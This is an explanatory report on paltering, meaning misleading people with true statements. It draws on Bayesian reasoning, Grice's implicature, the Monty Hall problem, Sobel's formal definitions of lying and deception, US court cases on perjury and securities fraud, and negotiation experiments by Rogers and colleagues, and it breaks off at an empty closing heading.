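# Paltering and selective disclosure: how listeners can learn from true but misleading statements

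## Why it matters how a true statement was chosen

Paltering is misleading people by telling them things that are true. Suppose the sponsor of a drug trial announces that some patients improved, but doesn't mention that most did not. Anyone who checks the announcement against the trial's records will find that it is true. The example comes from *A Computational Account of Epistemic Vigilance* (Fang, Hawkins and colleagues, 2025), which describes a hypothetical investigator on a drug company's payroll.

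A doctor who hears the announcement that "some patients improved" may well think better of the drug. Whether that is a mistake depends on how the sponsor chose this statement from all the true things it could have said about the trial, which the statement itself does not include. The doctor has some reason for optimism if the sponsor would have reported bad news just as readily, but very little if the sponsor had an agenda and would have found an improved patient to mention almost regardless of the results.

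### Evidence and odds

Bayes' rule makes this precise. It is the standard rule for revising a belief in the light of evidence, and its simplest form uses odds:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds on a hypothesis before the evidence comes in, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is how much more probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true than if it is false. Yudkowsky (2016), in *Introduction to Bayes' rule*, takes a patient from a population with one sick person for every four healthy ones, so that the prior odds of sickness are 1:4. A test comes back positive for 90% of the sick and for 30% of the healthy. The likelihood ratio of a positive result is therefore 3:1, and the posterior odds are 3:4, a probability of about 43%. (Medicine has its own names for the inputs, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's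 *Bayes’ Theorem* sets out: the 90% is the test's sensitivity, the 70% of healthy people who test negative is its specificity, and the share of sick people in the population is the baseline prevalence.)

How much a test result changes the odds that someone is sick depends only on the ratio of its probability in the sick to its probability in the healthy. A result that occurs in 90% of both groups leaves the odds unchanged.

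In all but very small trials, some patients will improve whether or not the drug works, because people often recover without treatment. The bare fact that some patients improved is nearly certain either way, so its likelihood ratio is close to 1:1 and it should change almost nobody's mind. If the announcement does change minds, listeners must be getting more from it than that fact.

### What listeners add to the words

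The philosopher H. P. Grice was the first to study systematically how speakers mean more than their sentences do. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Implicature*, Alan asks Barb whether she is going to Paul's party, and Barb replies that she has to work. Her sentence does not mention the party, yet Alan takes her to mean that she is not going. Grice called this kind of extra meaning an implicature.

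Grice's explanation assumes that people in conversation generally follow what he called the Cooperative Principle, which is to contribute what the shared purpose of the talk requires. Four maxims spell this out: speakers should say what is true and supported by adequate evidence (Quality), give as much information as the purpose needs (Quantity), be relevant (Relation), and be clear and brief (Manner). Hearers can then infer from what someone said what that person must have had in mind. Stokke's *Truthfulness and Gricean Cooperation* quotes Grice's general pattern for this inference. Applied to Barb, it runs roughly as follows. She has said that she has to work. There is no reason to suppose that she is not cooperating, and she could not be cooperating unless she thought that she was not going to the party. She knows that Alan can see this, and she has done nothing to stop him from thinking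 it. So she means that she is not going.

Suppose, though, that Barb does have to work and is going to the party afterwards. She hasn't lied, but Alan has inferred something false. His reasoning went wrong at the second step, where he assumed she was cooperating.

The sponsor's announcement depends on the same step, but it also supports an inference that leads to the truth. By the maxim of Quantity, "some" usually conveys "not all", because a cooperative speaker who could have said "all" would have said it. A listener who reasoned the same way about "most" would conclude that most patients did not improve, which is true. The misleading inference comes from the maxim of Relation. When someone reporting on a drug mentions patients who got better, the remark should be relevant to whether the drug works, and the obvious reading is that the drug helped them. Grice's theory does not settle which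 of these inferences a listener will draw. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry points out that the argument from "some" to "not all" would equally support "not several", which hardly anyone infers.

Experience with a type of message can help listeners work out what an omission means. In Grice's best-known example, a teacher writes a reference for a philosophy job and mentions only the candidate's excellent English and regular attendance at tutorials. Readers who know what references normally contain conclude that the candidate is no good at philosophy. A doctor who seldom reads sponsors' announcements knows less about what they normally contain, and so is less able to draw conclusions from what one leaves out.

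People will use implicatures to mislead when they gain from it. In *Strategies of Deception* (Franke, Dulcinati and Pouscoulous, 2019), 103 participants described a winning card to a partner, actually a computer program, who saw that card and a losing card but not which was which. Some participants were promised a bonus for steering the partner to the losing card. Suppose that every object on the winning card is a key, but only a few on the losing card are. "Some of the objects are keys" is then literally true of the winning card, but a partner who takes "some" to mean "not all" will pick the losing one. Of the 33 participants who competed against a partner that had taken descriptions at face value in training, 19 had learned that it did so. This small group most often chose the misleading description, while participants who had not learned how their partner behaved showed no clear pattern.

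Critics of Grice object that listeners often shouldn't assume that a speaker is cooperating. An interrogator, for example, would be foolish to assume this of a prisoner. If a prosecutor asks a defendant about being in the bank on the day of the robbery, the defendant may answer, "I took my mother to the hospital that day", in order to mislead the jury. Yet everyone in court understands what the defendant wants them to think. Stokke makes the same point with an example in which Louise asks Thelma whether she is OK to drive, and Thelma says that she hasn't been drinking. Louise knows that this is false but still understands that Thelma means she can drive. It seems, then, that a listener can understand an implicature without believing it or trusting the speaker at all.

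The backward reasoning that Grice described is an application of Bayes' rule, with the speaker's choice of words as the evidence. Scontras, Tessler and Franke (2021), in *A practical introduction to the Rational Speech Act modeling framework*, give an example with three objects: a blue square, a blue circle and a green square. A speaker who can use only one word to pick out an object says "blue", which literally fits the blue square and the blue circle equally well. But a speaker who meant the circle could have said "circle", which fits nothing else, and in their model such a speaker says "blue" only a third of the time. A speaker who meant the blue square has no word that singles it out, and says "blue" half the time. The likelihood ratio is 1/2 to 1/3, or 3:2, so the listener raises the probability of the blue square from 50% to 60% because the speaker didn't say "circle".

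### The host and the three doors

The Monty Hall problem, named after the host of the American game show *Let's Make a Deal*, shows the same thing without subtleties of language. One of three doors has a car behind it, and the other two have goats. The contestant picks door 1. The host, who knows where the car is, opens door 3 to reveal a goat and offers to let the contestant switch to door 2. Should the contestant switch?

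Most people think that switching makes no difference, since two doors remain and the car could be behind either. When the columnist Marilyn vos Savant wrote in *Parade* magazine in 1990 that the contestant should switch, she estimated that she received 10,000 letters, most of them disagreeing. Tierney (1991), in *Behind Monty Hall's Doors*, reports that people with PhDs signed close to 1,000 of the critical letters.

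The critics updated only on the fact that the car is not behind door 3. This would be true whether the car was behind door 1 or door 2, so it leaves the odds between those doors even. But the contestant has learned something more specific, that *the host opened door 3*. If the host must always open a door the contestant did not pick and reveal a goat, he has to open door 3 when the car is behind door 2. When the car is behind door 1, the contestant's pick, he can open either of the others, and if he tosses a coin he opens door 3 half the time. The likelihood ratio is therefore 2:1 in favour of door 2, and switching wins two times in three.

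In the Monty Hall problem, the chance that switching wins depends on the host's habits. Mueser and Granberg (1999), in *The Monty Hall Dilemma Revisited*, give a general formula. If the player has picked door 1 and the car is equally likely to be behind each door, the chance is b/(a + b). Here *a* is the probability that the host opens door 3 to reveal a goat if the car is behind door 1, and *b* is the probability that he does so if it is behind door 2.

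| What the host does | *a* (car behind door 1) | *b* (car behind door 2) | Chance that switching wins |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always reveals a goat behind an unpicked door, tossing a coin if he has two to choose from | 1/2 | 1 | 2/3 |
| The same, but opens door 3 whenever he can | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| The same, but avoids door 3 whenever he can | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Opens one of the three doors at random | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/2 |
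| Opens another door only if the contestant has already picked the car, then tosses a coin | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

In every row, the contestant sees a goat behind door 3, and the host has shown the truth.

Grünwald and Halpern, in *Updating Probabilities*, call the host's rule his protocol and state when a listener can safely ignore it. Updating on content alone gives the right answer if the report was equally probable in every situation it leaves open, which here means that *a* must equal *b*. This condition is hard to meet. A host who must reveal a goat can report door 2 or door 3, and *Robust Probability Updating* (2015) notes that when the car is equally likely to be behind any door, updating on content must give the wrong answer for at least one of these reports. If the car is behind door 2, he always opens door 3, so that report meets the condition only if he also always opens door 3 when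 the car is behind door 1. By the same argument, the other report meets it only if he always opens door 2 when the car is behind door 1, and he cannot do both.

Hall has played the version of the game in the last row of the table. At Tierney's request, he ran the game at his dining table, first under the usual rules. The contestant won four cars in ten rounds of sticking and eight in ten rounds of switching. Hall then reread vos Savant's column and noticed that it did not require the host to offer a switch. From then on, when the contestant picked a goat, Hall opened that door and ended the round, and when the contestant picked the car, Hall offered the switch. The contestant kept switching and lost every time. The statistician Persi Diaconis told Tierney that, strictly, the question "cannot be answered without knowing the motivation of the host".

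Mueser and Granberg gave versions of the Monty Hall puzzle to 328 students and found that the host's motives affected their choices more than his protocol did. The first time students saw the puzzle, 19% switched doors when the instructions spelled out the usual rules and 18% switched when the host opened a door at random, although switching doubles the chance of winning under the usual rules and gains nothing when the host chooses at random. When the instructions left the protocol open but stated what the host wanted, 30% switched for a host who hoped they would win and 11% for one who hoped they would lose. The questions were hypothetical, and each student in the comparison of motives saw both kinds of host, which may have drawn attention to the difference. Mueser and Granberg interpret the results to mean that about 70% of the students would stick with their first door in any version,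 and that about 20% responded to the host's motives where these mattered.

### Three patients and one record

The example below, invented for this report, adds numbers to the drug trial so that a reader can check each step by hand. Later sections return to it.

A drug is either good and helps 3/4 of patients, or bad and helps 1/4. The listener starts out believing there is a 50% chance that the drug is good. In each round, a speaker sees the records of three new patients, each marked "improved" or "not improved", and shows the listener one. The speaker cannot forge or alter a record, so whatever the listener sees is true. The listener knows there were three records but never sees the other two.

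| Patients improved, out of three | Probability if the drug is good | Probability if the drug is bad | Likelihood ratio, good to bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 27/64 | 1/64 | 27:1 |
| 2 | 27/64 | 9/64 | 3:1 |
| 1 | 9/64 | 27/64 | 1:3 |
| 0 | 1/64 | 27/64 | 1:27 |

(To take the second row: with a good drug, any particular pair of patients improves while the third does not with probability 3/4 × 3/4 × 1/4 = 9/64, and there are three such pairs.)

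If the speaker drew a record at random, "improved" would come up with probability 3/4 for a good drug and 1/4 for a bad one. The likelihood ratio would be 3:1, so the listener's probability that the drug is good would rise from 50% to 75%.

An informative speaker does better by choosing the true statement that best leads the listener to the truth. As the table shows, two or three improvements favour the good drug, and one or none favours the bad one. The speaker therefore shows a record from the majority, which always exists with three patients. The listener sees "improved" whenever at least two patients improved, which has probability 27/64 + 27/64 = 27/32 if the drug is good and 9/64 + 1/64 = 5/32 if it is bad.

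The likelihood ratio is now 27:5, so a single record of improvement raises the listener's probability from 50% to 27/32, or about 84%. It counts for more than an identical record drawn at random because, coming from this speaker, it also means that at least one of the two unseen patients improved.

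## Paltering, lying and silence told apart

The informative speaker in the three-patients example shows a record of improvement only when most of the patients improved. A speaker who wants to sell the drug can show one even when only one patient improved. The record is genuine, but a listener who assumes the speaker is informative will wrongly conclude that most patients improved.

The *American Heritage Dictionary* defines paltering loosely, as acting insincerely or misleadingly. Schauer and Zeckhauser (2009), in *Paltering*, define it more precisely by comparing it with lying. They argue that a lie in the full sense has three elements: the speaker intends to deceive, the words are literally false, and the listener comes to hold a false belief. A palter involves the intent to deceive and the false belief, but the words are not literally false. Their first examples come from their own hobbies.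 Schauer makes furniture, and when a friend admires the workmanship of a desk that Schauer bought in a shop, he can say "thank you" and let the friend think he built it. Zeckhauser plays tournament bridge, and can mention reaching the finals of a world pairs championship without adding that a tenth of the pairs do.

The definition covers many methods. People with PhDs palter when they book a hotel room as "Dr." in the hope that the staff will take them for wealthy physicians. Advertisers palter when they print a government warning about mail tampering on an envelope and leave off the return address. Schauer and Zeckhauser even include some silences, as when a person who looks like a celebrity notices the special treatment and doesn't correct the mistake. They are less sure about a used-car dealer who calls a car a "cream puff", since almost every buyer knows how dealers talk.

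### One car, three deceptions

Rogers, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2017), in *Artful Paltering*, use the word more narrowly, for "the active use of truthful statements to convey a misleading impression". They class misleading silence separately, as lying by omission, and illustrate the difference with a used car. Its owner knows that it drives very smoothly and started without trouble last week at −5 °F (about −21 °C), but also that it failed to start twice in the past year and needed a mechanic both times. A potential buyer remarks that the car seems to work perfectly and has probably had no mechanical problems.

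| | Lie by omission | Palter | Lie by commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the buyer does next | Changes the subject | Asks whether the car has ever had problems | Asks whether the car has ever had problems |
| How the seller responds | Does not correct the buyer | Says that it drives smoothly and started last week in the cold | Says that it has never had problems |
| Does the seller make a claim? | No | Yes | Yes |
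| Is the claim true? | No claim to assess | Yes | No |
| Is the seller active or passive? | Passive | Active | Active |
| Does the seller address the issue? | No | Indirectly | Directly |

The first two questions about the seller's claim are enough to separate the three forms, because this scheme treats active deception and making a claim as the same thing. The advertiser's envelope has no obvious place in it, since it deceives actively with hardly any claim. The scheme works well for conversation, and people learn it easily. After reading the definitions, 100 online participants classified palters about as accurately as they did the two kinds of lie.

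Like the sponsor's announcement, the palter in the table depends on the maxim of Relation. The buyer asked about the car's whole history but was told only that it started well in the cold last week, and will naturally take this as a sign that it has no history of trouble.

Rogers and colleagues call this a prompted palter, because it answers a question. An unprompted palter is one the speaker volunteers. In their example, a recruiter has interviewed ten people for a job and found only one, Claire, good enough. While negotiating with her, the recruiter mentions that more than 100 people applied and that the ten interviewed had the strongest credentials, which leads Claire to imagine that she has nine rivals.

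### What counts as an omission

Fang and colleagues use both "paltering" and "lying by omission" to mean selective truth-telling. Both terms therefore apply to their investigator, who reports that some patients improved but leaves out that most did not. The two overlap because anyone who misleads with a selected fact also leaves out other facts, and Rogers and colleagues accept that paltering can involve a failure to disclose. Schauer and Zeckhauser also blur the distinction by counting a convenient silence as a palter.

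From here on, "paltering" has the narrower meaning that Rogers and colleagues gave it, and "lying by omission" means misleading someone by staying silent. The difference matters to listeners because they can examine what a palterer says. A seller whose car had never had a problem could simply have said so, and a buyer who thinks of this has reason to be suspicious of a reply about the weather. When a seller doesn't respond to a buyer's passing remark, the buyer has less to go on. The seller may be hiding something, but may also have missed the remark or not thought it needed a reply.

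The remedies also differ. Once the buyer asks directly about the trouble, the seller can no longer stay silent unnoticed and must admit it, lie, palter or visibly refuse to answer. A direct question offers less protection against paltering, because the seller may answer it with a palter. Checking the seller's claims against the facts will expose a lie by commission, but not a palter such as the true statement that the car started in the cold.

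Selective disclosure overlaps with paltering, but it doesn't always create a false impression. Suppose that all three patients improved and the speaker who wants to sell the drug shows one of their records. The speaker chose that record to influence the listener, and would have shown an improved patient even if there had been only one. But a listener who concludes that most patients improved is right.

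### Lying and deceiving in Sobel's model

So far the definitions have relied on everyday notions of a misleading impression. The economist Joel Sobel gives formal ones. In Sobel (2019), *Lying and Deception in Games*, a sender knows the state of the world, written θ, and sends a message to a receiver who does not. Some messages have an accepted meaning, which always takes the form "θ is in this set of possibilities". Such a message is

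- a lie if θ is outside the set;
- true if θ is in the set;
- the whole truth if θ is the only member of the set.

In the three-patients example, let θ be the number of patients who improved. A record of improvement means "one, two or three". If one patient improved, the record is true but not the whole truth, which would be "one". Sobel prefers to call such a message true, but remarks that it could be called a "lie of omission", which is closer to Fang and colleagues' usage than to Rogers and colleagues'. A forged set of records showing three improvements would be a lie.

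None of this depends on how the receiver interprets the message or on what the sender wants. Many philosophers would object that a lie also requires an intention to deceive. Sobel replies partly with evidence about how people use the word "lie". Coleman and Kay wrote eight stories covering every combination of three features: the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. All three features made people more likely to call a statement a lie, but the speaker's belief counted most. The four stories people most often called lies were the four in which the speaker believed the statement to be false.

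Deception, by contrast, does depend on the receiver's beliefs. In Sobel's definition, a message *m* is deceptive if the sender could have sent another message *n* such that

beliefs after *m* = *p* × beliefs after *n* + (1 − *p*) × beliefs that rule out the truth

where *p* is at least 0 and less than 1, and *n* would have left the truth with some probability. In other words, *m* leaves the receiver with the beliefs that *n* would have produced, diluted with error. When there are only two possibilities, this means that the receiver gives the truth a lower probability after *m* than after *n*.

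A listener wants to know whether most of the three patients improved, and thinks the speaker drew the record at random. This listener puts the probability at 52/64, or about 81%, after seeing a record of improvement, and at 12/64, or about 19%, after seeing a record of no improvement. (Averaged over good and bad drugs, the chances of three, two, one and no improvements are 28, 36, 36 and 28 in 128. A random draw shows an improved patient in all of the first group, two-thirds of the second and one-third of the third, which gives 28 + 24 + 12 = 64 cases. Most patients improved in 52 of these.) If only one patient improved and the speaker shows that patient's record, the listener gives the truth, that most did not improve, a probability of about 19%. Either of the other records would have made it about 81%. The message is true but deceptive, and *p* is 12/52.

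If the listener ignored the speaker, every message would leave them with the same beliefs, so none could be deceptive. Sobel considers this essential to any notion of deception, because a sender is not responsible for errors that no message could have changed.

The definition compares a message with what else the sender could have said, and gives no special weight to the receiver's earlier beliefs. A message can therefore bring the receiver closer to the truth and still be deceptive, if another would have done better. Silence is also deceptive if it leaves the receiver's beliefs unchanged when the sender knew something that would have improved them. So is telling part of the truth to someone who would have understood all of it. This standard is demanding, and many people whom nobody would ordinarily accuse of deception would fail it. The informative speaker does not count as deceptive because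 the rules of the example allow only one record, and no other record would have served the listener better.

Sobel's definitions of lying and deception are independent. A seller who overstates a product's quality to customers who expect exactly that much exaggeration is lying, but the customers still form accurate beliefs. Paltering is the reverse case, a true message that deceives, but it also requires that the speaker intend to deceive.

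### Hard cases

In a television interview on 21 January 1998, Jim Lehrer asked President Bill Clinton about Monica Lewinsky: "You had no sexual relationship with this young woman?" Clinton answered, "There is not a sexual relationship—that is accurate." The relationship had ended months earlier. Rogers and colleagues treat the answer as a model example of paltering, because the present tense made it true and many viewers took it to cover the past. But Lehrer had asked about the past, and "that is accurate" can be heard as confirming that there had never been a relationship, which was false. Heard that way, the answer was a lie, so whether it counts as a palter depends on whether one judges the sentence alone or together with the question.

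Schauer and Zeckhauser chose another of Clinton's denials, "I did not have sexual relations with that woman", whose truth depends on what "sexual relations" includes. They stress that such statements are deniable. Listeners often mishear careful wording and repeat it inaccurately, so the speaker benefits from the obvious interpretation and can later point to the exact words and claim that people misunderstood.

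A speaker can also mislead by stating the very fact the listener wants. Suppose the buyer asks about problems, and the car's owner rolls their eyes and truthfully says, "Oh yes, it's refused to start twice this year," so that the buyer takes it for a joke. The owner has paltered by using a true statement to create a false belief, but has held nothing back, so this is not selective disclosure. Sobel points out that ironic statements usually count as lies under a definition based on accepted meanings, even when everyone understands them. The owner exploits the same gap between a sentence's accepted meaning and what the listener takes the speaker to mean, but with a true sentence.

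True statements can also mislead by accident. Suppose a nurse tells a visitor about the one patient she saw that morning, who happened to have improved, and the visitor concludes that the drug works. She has not paltered, because she did not intend the visitor to conclude this. On Sobel's account, she has not deceived the visitor either if she expected him to draw no conclusion from a single case, because deception depends on the sender's own understanding of how the receiver will respond. But her intentions matter to what the visitor should believe only through their effect on which patient she mentioned. If she always talks about patients who have improved because she enjoys good news, her report is as weak a guide to the drug as a salesman's would be. Similarly, a Monty Hall host who opens door 3 whenever he can gives the contestant the same evidence whether he does it from malice or because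 that door is nearest.

The hardest case to classify is a selective report to someone who sees through it. Schauer and Zeckhauser set it aside, since they study only successful palters. Rogers and colleagues focus on whether the speaker tries to influence the listener's beliefs, which is more useful for a listener. If paltering had to succeed, the same statement, made for the same reason, would stop counting as paltering once the audience grew wary.

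The blog post *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* explores the problem with a story about fireflies, in which "intent" can only mean that a signal benefits its sender. A firefly approaches a spot that holds a mate with probability 1/3, a predator with probability 1/6 and nothing otherwise. Potential mates flash. Predators then evolve the same flash and lure fireflies to their deaths, which is plainly deceptive. But the prey eventually adapt, and a flash comes to mean a mate with probability 2/3 and a predator with probability 1/3. A firefly that sees a predator's flash now *raises* its estimate of a predator from 1/6 to 1/3. The flash has made the firefly's belief about what is there more accurate, so if deception means making that belief less accurate, the flash no longer deceives. The philosophers Don Fallis and Peter Lewis, whom the post quotes, accept this conclusion, although they agree that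 the flash seems deceptive.

A commenter under *Maybe Lying Can't Exist?!* gives a case that makes the conclusion hard to accept. Suppose that of every 100 people, 49 are good and 51 are evil, and that all of them tell the truth except two of the evil ones, who lie. You ask a stranger, "Are you good?" and the stranger says yes. Of the 100 people, 51 would say yes, and 49 of those are good. If the stranger is in fact an evil liar, the answer has raised your probability of that from 2% to about 4%, which is closer to the truth. But it has also raised your probability that the stranger is good from 49% to 96%, so the lie has misled you even though you allowed for the correct proportion of liars.

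Whether a statement moves a listener towards the truth therefore depends on the question the listener cares about. A doctor reading the sponsor's announcement wants to know whether the drug works, and can end up further from the answer even after correctly allowing for the sponsor's habits. More often, a doctor who expects sponsors to mention only good news will learn little about how the trial went, but won't believe anything false because of the announcement. Sobel would still call the announcement deceptive if the sponsor could have published the full results.

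### Perjury and fraud in US law

American courts face the same distinctions because some laws punish only false statements, while others also cover misleading ones. The leading perjury case is the Supreme Court's 1973 decision in *Bronston v. United States*. At a 1966 bankruptcy hearing for Samuel Bronston's film production company, a creditor's lawyer asked him whether he had any Swiss bank accounts. He said no. The lawyer asked whether he ever had. "The company had an account there for about six months, in Zurich," Bronston replied. Both answers were true, but Bronston had also kept a personal account in Geneva for nearly five years and drawn more than $180,000 from it.

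A jury convicted Bronston of perjury, and an appeals court upheld the conviction, reasoning that half of the truth can be a lie "by negative implication". The Supreme Court unanimously reversed. The perjury statute applies to a witness who states something he does not believe, and in the Court's view this does not include a witness who only implies it. The Court accepted that in casual conversation one might reasonably take Bronston to mean that he had never had a personal account. Its explanation was close to Grice's. A questioner may assume that a competent witness would not give an irrelevant answer, and the company's account is relevant only if Bronston is also denying that he had one himself. But the Court held that in a courtroom the lawyer is responsible for noticing that an answer does not fit the question and asking again. The justices also worried that if juries could convict people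 for an intent to mislead, honest witnesses who gave muddled answers would be at risk.

The Court reached a similar conclusion about a different statute in *Thompson v. United States* (2025). Patrick Thompson had taken out three loans from one bank, for $110,000, $20,000 and $89,000. After the bank failed, he disputed an invoice for about $269,000, which included interest, and said that he had borrowed $110,000. Prosecutors charged him under a law against making "any false statement" to influence the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation, which was now collecting the loans. The lower courts upheld his conviction because his statements were at least misleading. The Supreme Court held that a misleading statement was not enough, since it can be true. One of its examples is a surgeon who tells a patient, "I've done a hundred of these surgeries," when 99 of the patients died.

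*Thompson* leaves room to treat some apparent palters as lies, because the Court agreed that context helps determine whether a statement is false. Thompson himself conceded that his words would have been false in answer to the question "did you borrow $269,000?" Justice Alito, in a separate opinion, imagined a mother who finds an empty plate and asks her daughter whether she ate all the cookies. The girl, who ate all twelve, says, "I ate three." Her words are true taken alone, but in context they mean that she ate *only* three, which is false. The Court in *Bronston* had similarly doubted that "five" would be a true answer from someone who had entered a store 50 times and was asked how many times. It thought Bronston's own answer was different because it visibly failed to address the question, which gave the lawyer a warning that "five" would not have given. The Court sent the question of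 whether Thompson's statements were false in context back to the appeals court.

The Supreme Court was lenient towards Bronston partly because someone was there to cross-examine him. In a footnote, it observed that fraud law goes further than perjury law in punishing false impressions created from selected truths, because in fraud cases the speaker usually decides what to present and how to arrange it. A company likewise decides what to tell investors in its filings. Rule 10b-5(b) of US securities law accordingly forbids companies both to make false statements about important facts and to omit an important fact if the omission makes their statements misleading.

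*Macquarie Infrastructure Corp. v. Moab Partners, L. P.* (2024) concerned the limit of that rule. A Macquarie subsidiary stored a fuel oil containing about 3% sulfur. In 2016 a United Nations agency adopted a 0.5% cap on sulfur in shipping fuel, to take effect by 2020. Macquarie did not discuss the cap in its public offering documents. In 2018 it announced that customers were renting less storage, partly because the market for this oil was declining, and its share price fell by about 41%. Moab, an investor, sued.

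The Supreme Court unanimously held that Rule 10b-5(b) covers half-truths but not "pure omissions", in which a company says nothing and the circumstances give its silence no particular meaning. It compared a half-truth to a child telling his parents that he had dessert when he ate a whole cake, and a pure omission to the child not mentioning the cake at all. A half-truth in this sense is close to a palter, and a pure omission is close to a lie by omission, although a silent company need not know of any mistaken belief it is leaving uncorrected. The Court did not decide how misleading a statement must be to count as a half-truth. Companies still cannot always keep quiet, because Section 11(a) of the Securities Act makes them liable for leaving required facts out of a registration statement, and regulators can enforce disclosure rules themselves.

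Moab and the US government had argued that investors could draw a conclusion from Macquarie's silence. Regulations require companies to report known trends that are likely to affect their business, and investors know this, so a report that mentions no such trend suggests that there is none. The Court rejected the argument because the rule refers to "statements made", and treating every missing disclosure as a half-truth would make those words redundant. The Court decided only what the rule covers and left open whether a reasonable investor would draw the inference.

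## Why speakers palter, and whether it is less wrong than lying

Samuel Bronston had a legal reason to prefer a true answer, since only a false one could be perjury. But people also palter where no such law applies. In a series of studies, Rogers and colleagues examined how often people palter in negotiations and how it benefits and harms them.

They surveyed 184 executives taking a negotiation course at Harvard Business School. The executives read definitions of the three kinds of deception and answered the same questions about each.

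| | Palter | Lie by omission | Lie by commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do it in some or most of their negotiations | 52% | 57% | 21% |
| Think they are being honest when they do it | 32% | 23% | 5% |
| Do it to get a better deal | 88% | 91% | 84% |

The executives usually paltered and lied for the same reason, to get a better deal, so that motive does not explain why so many more of them paltered than lied outright. Paltering may have been more common because it seemed more honest to them. Almost a third saw their palters as honest, and hardly any saw their lies that way. But people who see nothing dishonest in a palter will also find it easier to admit to one, so the real difference may be smaller than the survey suggests.

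### Paltering when lying pays more

Rogers and colleagues then ran an experiment with 550 online participants that rewarded lying more than paltering. Participants imagined that they were selling the car that had twice failed to start, and that a buyer had emailed to ask whether it had ever had problems. Some could reply with either the truth or a palter, and the rest with either the truth or a lie. A sale earned a $1 bonus, and the chance of a sale was 30% after the truth, 60% after the palter and 80% after the lie. Misleading the buyer therefore raised the expected bonus by 30 cents for participants who could palter and by 50 cents for those who could lie. Even so, 71% of those who could palter did so, compared with 55% of those who could lie.

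Participants also rated the misleading message on a seven-point scale that combined how honest, how ethical and how free of deception it was. The palter averaged 4.05 and the lie 2.12. Once the researchers allowed for these ratings, which message a participant could send no longer made a significant difference. This fits the idea that people palter to protect their view of themselves as moral, but it is not conclusive. Participants gave the ratings after choosing, so some may have been justifying what they had just done, and none of them had to choose between a palter and a lie.

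### What a palter gains and costs

To see how palters affect a listener, the researchers had 80 students sell a piece of land, face to face, to a buyer secretly working for them. The land was worth $36–44 million for ordinary housing but more than $60 million for commercial development. The buyer ran a company that built homes, but planned to use this site commercially. When the seller asked about the plan, the buyer told the truth, lied and said it was residential, or paltered with answers such as "We have only ever developed residential property before."

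Each seller then wrote down the lowest price they would accept, knowing that a higher sale price meant a larger cash bonus. Afterwards they opened an envelope that revealed the buyer's real plan.

| Buyer's answer | Sellers who believed the plan was commercial | Average lowest price | Trust before the envelope (1–7) | Change in trust afterwards | Honesty rating afterwards (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
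| Truth | 92% | $53.64 million | 4.67 | +0.56 | 5.99 |
| Palter | 8% | $46.46 million | 5.05 | −1.85 | 2.98 |
| Lie | 3% | $45.23 million | 4.82 | −2.24 | 2.32 |

The palter misled almost as many sellers as the lie did, and lowered the price they would accept by about $7 million. Sellers trusted all three kinds of buyer about equally until they opened the envelope. Their willingness to deal with the same buyer again then fell by about two points on a seven-point scale, whether the buyer had paltered or lied.

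None of the differences between palterers and liars was statistically significant, but with only 80 sellers in three groups, the study could easily have missed a modest one. In a larger online version, 155 people read about a similar sale and then learned what the buyer had known. They rated their trust at 2.54 for a buyer who had paltered, 2.18 for one who had lied and 3.54 for an honest one. Trust was again slightly higher for palterers than for liars, but not significantly.

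The buyers in the face-to-face sale followed a script, but in another experiment both sides were ordinary participants, who bargained by online chat in 98 pairs. The researchers told some buyers to palter about their plans and others to answer honestly. Among the pairs that reached a deal, buyers told to palter made $1.6 million more profit in the game. However, 15% of their negotiations failed, compared with 2% in the honest group, and with the failures included, the two groups' average profits were almost identical ($10.6 million and $10.5 million). By the researchers' count, only 51% of the buyers told to answer honestly told the truth about their plans, and 20% paltered anyway.

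### How palterers and their targets judge the act

After the online negotiations, buyers in the paltering group rated their own honesty at 5.0 out of 7, while sellers who had learned about the plan rated the buyers' honesty at 2.8. Rogers and colleagues attribute this gap to a "broken mental model" in which palterers think about the truth of their words while their targets think about the false impression, so palterers don't foresee how angry their targets will be.

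The evidence that palterers fail to foresee how their targets will judge them is weaker than it first appears. Even in the honest group, buyers rated themselves higher than sellers rated them (6.1 versus 4.6). Paltering widened this gap by only about 0.7 points, which fell just short of statistical significance. An earlier experiment with 258 people found a clearer difference. Participants who imagined paltering about a car they were selling rated their own conduct at 3.42 out of 7, while those who imagined buying it rated the seller's at 2.49. But the buyers had read that the seller knowingly withheld the facts while creating the opposite impression, and that description was likely to make them judge the seller harshly. None of the experiments asked palterers to predict what their targets would think, so the claim that they fail to foresee it remains an inference.

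Being asked a direct question makes people think worse of their own palters. In the last experiment, 255 participants imagined selling a car to someone who wrote, "I assume the engine has problems." For half of them, the buyer also asked whether that was correct. All the sellers gave the same reply, that the car drove smoothly and had started in freezing weather. Those who were asked rated their conduct lower, at 2.74 compared with 3.41 for the others, and felt more obliged to say something about the engine. The paper's abstract attributes this judgement to the targets of palters, but all the participants played sellers and judged themselves.

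### Where the data came from

Francesca Gino, who co-wrote *Artful Paltering*, was later accused of fabricating data in other research, which she denies. Many Co-Authors' *Paper #49*, a web page, collects her four co-authors' public answers about where this paper's data came from. Todd Rogers, Michael Norton and Maurice Schweitzer all say that Gino was involved in collecting data only for the survey of executives. Richard Zeckhauser answered "don't know" for every study. Rogers still has the raw survey data and has posted it online. The doubt therefore concerns the figures for how often executives palter, not the experiments.

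Harvard revoked Gino's tenure in 2025. Chavez (2026) reports in *Federal Judge Dismisses Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino’s Claims, Averting Trial* that in November 2026 a federal judge ruled for the university on all eight claims in her lawsuit, but stressed that the ruling did not determine whether she had committed misconduct. Later that month, Gino asked the judge to reconsider her breach of contract claim. Chavez and Devine Guzmán (2026) report in *Former HBS Professor Francesca Gino Asks Court to Reconsider Ruling* that the court has not entered a final judgment and that Harvard's defamation claim against her is still pending. The four papers at issue date from 2012, 2014, 2015 and 2020, so they do not include the 2017 paper on paltering.

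### Misleading or merely unhelpful

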